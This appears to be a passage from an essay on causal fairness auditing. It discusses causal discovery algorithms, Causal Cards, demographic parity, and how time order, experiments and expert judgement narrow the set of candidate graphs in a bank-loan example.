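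The three algorithms should not be given equal weight, and Zanna and colleagues do not treat them as equally credible. PC assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and FCI does not, so where PC draws an arrow and FCI leaves a circle, the arrow may depend on that assumption. The choice of variables also matters. On a smaller set of variables from the same dataset, Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues found that GES drew no direct arrow from sex to income.

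The categories also describe only whether a path exists, not how strong it is. A visible path may carry an effect well below ε, and many weak paths may add up to a large effect. The categories therefore cannot replace the three verdicts, but they are useful when an auditor has a graph and no reliable estimates.

Zanna and colleagues propose a form called a Causal Card to keep a finding's qualifications attached to it. The card records the specific claim and its context, the graphs considered, the important assumptions and omissions, and how stable the finding is across alternatives. It also records whether the claim is rated stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and what the institution decided to do. Each claim is rated separately because one graph may support a claim about sex and leave a claim about race open. The card for the Adult dataset rules out any categorical claim based on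 a single algorithm.

Even when a finding is unresolved, the institution may take precautions, order a review or restrict the software's use if the possible harm is serious. But the proposal has no general rule for which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include, so it leaves this choice, the hardest one, to the user. Its proponents also have not tested whether auditors and managers would use the cards as intended.

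Sceptics might conclude that auditors should stay with statistical criteria such as demographic parity, which has the advantage that a certificate for it needs no δ_graph. With 395 records, an auditor who observed the bank approving 62% of non-followers and 38% of followers could report a gap of 14 to 34 points with 95% confidence, whatever the causal graph.

The reply is that the bank cannot tell from the gap alone what to change, because, as Kilbertus and colleagues note, different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. A bank that dismisses the gap as a matter of geography is assuming something about the causal arrow between religion and neighbourhood. Drawing a causal graph makes that assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. I accept this as an argument for drawing graphs, but it does not justify reporting a single number from a graph that may be wrong.

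### Evidence that narrows the class

Time order is the easiest evidence to obtain, but it depends on how one defines the variables. "Neighbourhood" does not clearly come before or after religion, because people can move house before or after they convert. If the bank instead recorded where applicants lived at age ten and their religion as adults, the neighbourhood could not be an effect of the adult religion.

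Knowing the time order helps less when hidden causes are possible. If religion (A) comes before neighbourhood (C), the undirected edge between them in a CPDAG becomes A → C, and the total effect of religion on loans is 0.24. In a PAG, the same knowledge gives only A ∘→ C, which rules out neighbourhood as a cause of religion but not a hidden cause of both. The effect can still be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.32.

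Experiments can measure direct bias without a causal graph. Researchers can't assign religions at random, but they can send a bank's officers otherwise identical applications that suggest different religions. If software makes the decisions, the bank can change the input itself. Neither experiment shows whether religion influences where people live.

For that, one could study a lottery that offers some people housing in another part of the city. If there are no hidden common causes, comparing those who moved because of the lottery with similar people who stayed would distinguish all three of the bank's graphs:

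| What changes after a random move | Graph |
|---|---|
| Loans only | Chain: A → C → Y |
| Religion and loans | Fork: A ← C → Y |
| Religion only | Reversed chain: A ← C ← Y |

*Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) shows that data from interventions give a smaller equivalence class even with hidden causes and selection after the treatment. In the bank's case, if assigning neighbourhoods by lottery left religion unchanged, that would show that neighbourhood doesn't cause religion, but not whether religion influences neighbourhood or the two share a hidden cause.

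Experts can supply the direction of individual edges, and some directions are more useful than others. In the earlier case, where A has undirected edges to two non-adjacent features, X1 and X2, learning that X1 → A leaves only one of the three possible graphs, while learning that A → X1 leaves two. An arrow between two features far from A may rule out many graphs without changing the total effect.

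Experts who cannot draw a whole graph may still be able to sort its variables into groups. The standard fairness model, which *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses, requires only a division into confounders and mediators. It does not specify the arrows within each group, but it assumes that the groups share no hidden causes. The bank would still have to settle the disputed arrow to classify neighbourhood as a confounder or a mediator.

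Expert knowledge also brings its own risk of error, which a certificate has to count:

δ = δ_graph + δ_est + δ_expert

If an auditor relies on five arrows and is 99% sure of each, δ_expert can be as high as 5%. That would use up a 5% allowance, leaving none for errors in testing independences or estimating effects.
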